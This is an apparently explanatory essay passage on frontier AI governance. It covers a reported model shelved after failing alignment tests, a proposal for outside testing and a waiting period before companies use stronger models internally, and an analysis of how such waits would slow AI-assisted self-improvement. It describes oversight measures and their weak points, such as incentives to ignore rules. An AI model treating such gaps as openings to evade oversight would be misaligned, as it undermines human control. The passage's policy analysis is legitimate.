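Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model fell short of the company's standards in tests of *alignment*, meaning how well a system's behaviour matches what its developers intend. So a leading company was willing to give up a product for safety reasons. But customers waited only weeks for a successor, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company can also still use a cancelled model internally, where it could speed up AI research.

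In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model internally to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

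The waiting period would have little effect at first but a large one if self-improvement sped up AI research. Suppose each generation of AI needs the previous one's help. If a generation takes 12 months, a three-month wait stretches it to 15 months and slows progress by a fifth. If a generation took only one month, the same wait would stretch it to four months and slow progress by three-quarters. The rule would therefore slow progress most when people had the least time to check each new system. A company or country would also gain the most from ignoring the rule at that point, so the rule would need international enforcement, which Genewein and colleagues think may be unrealistic.
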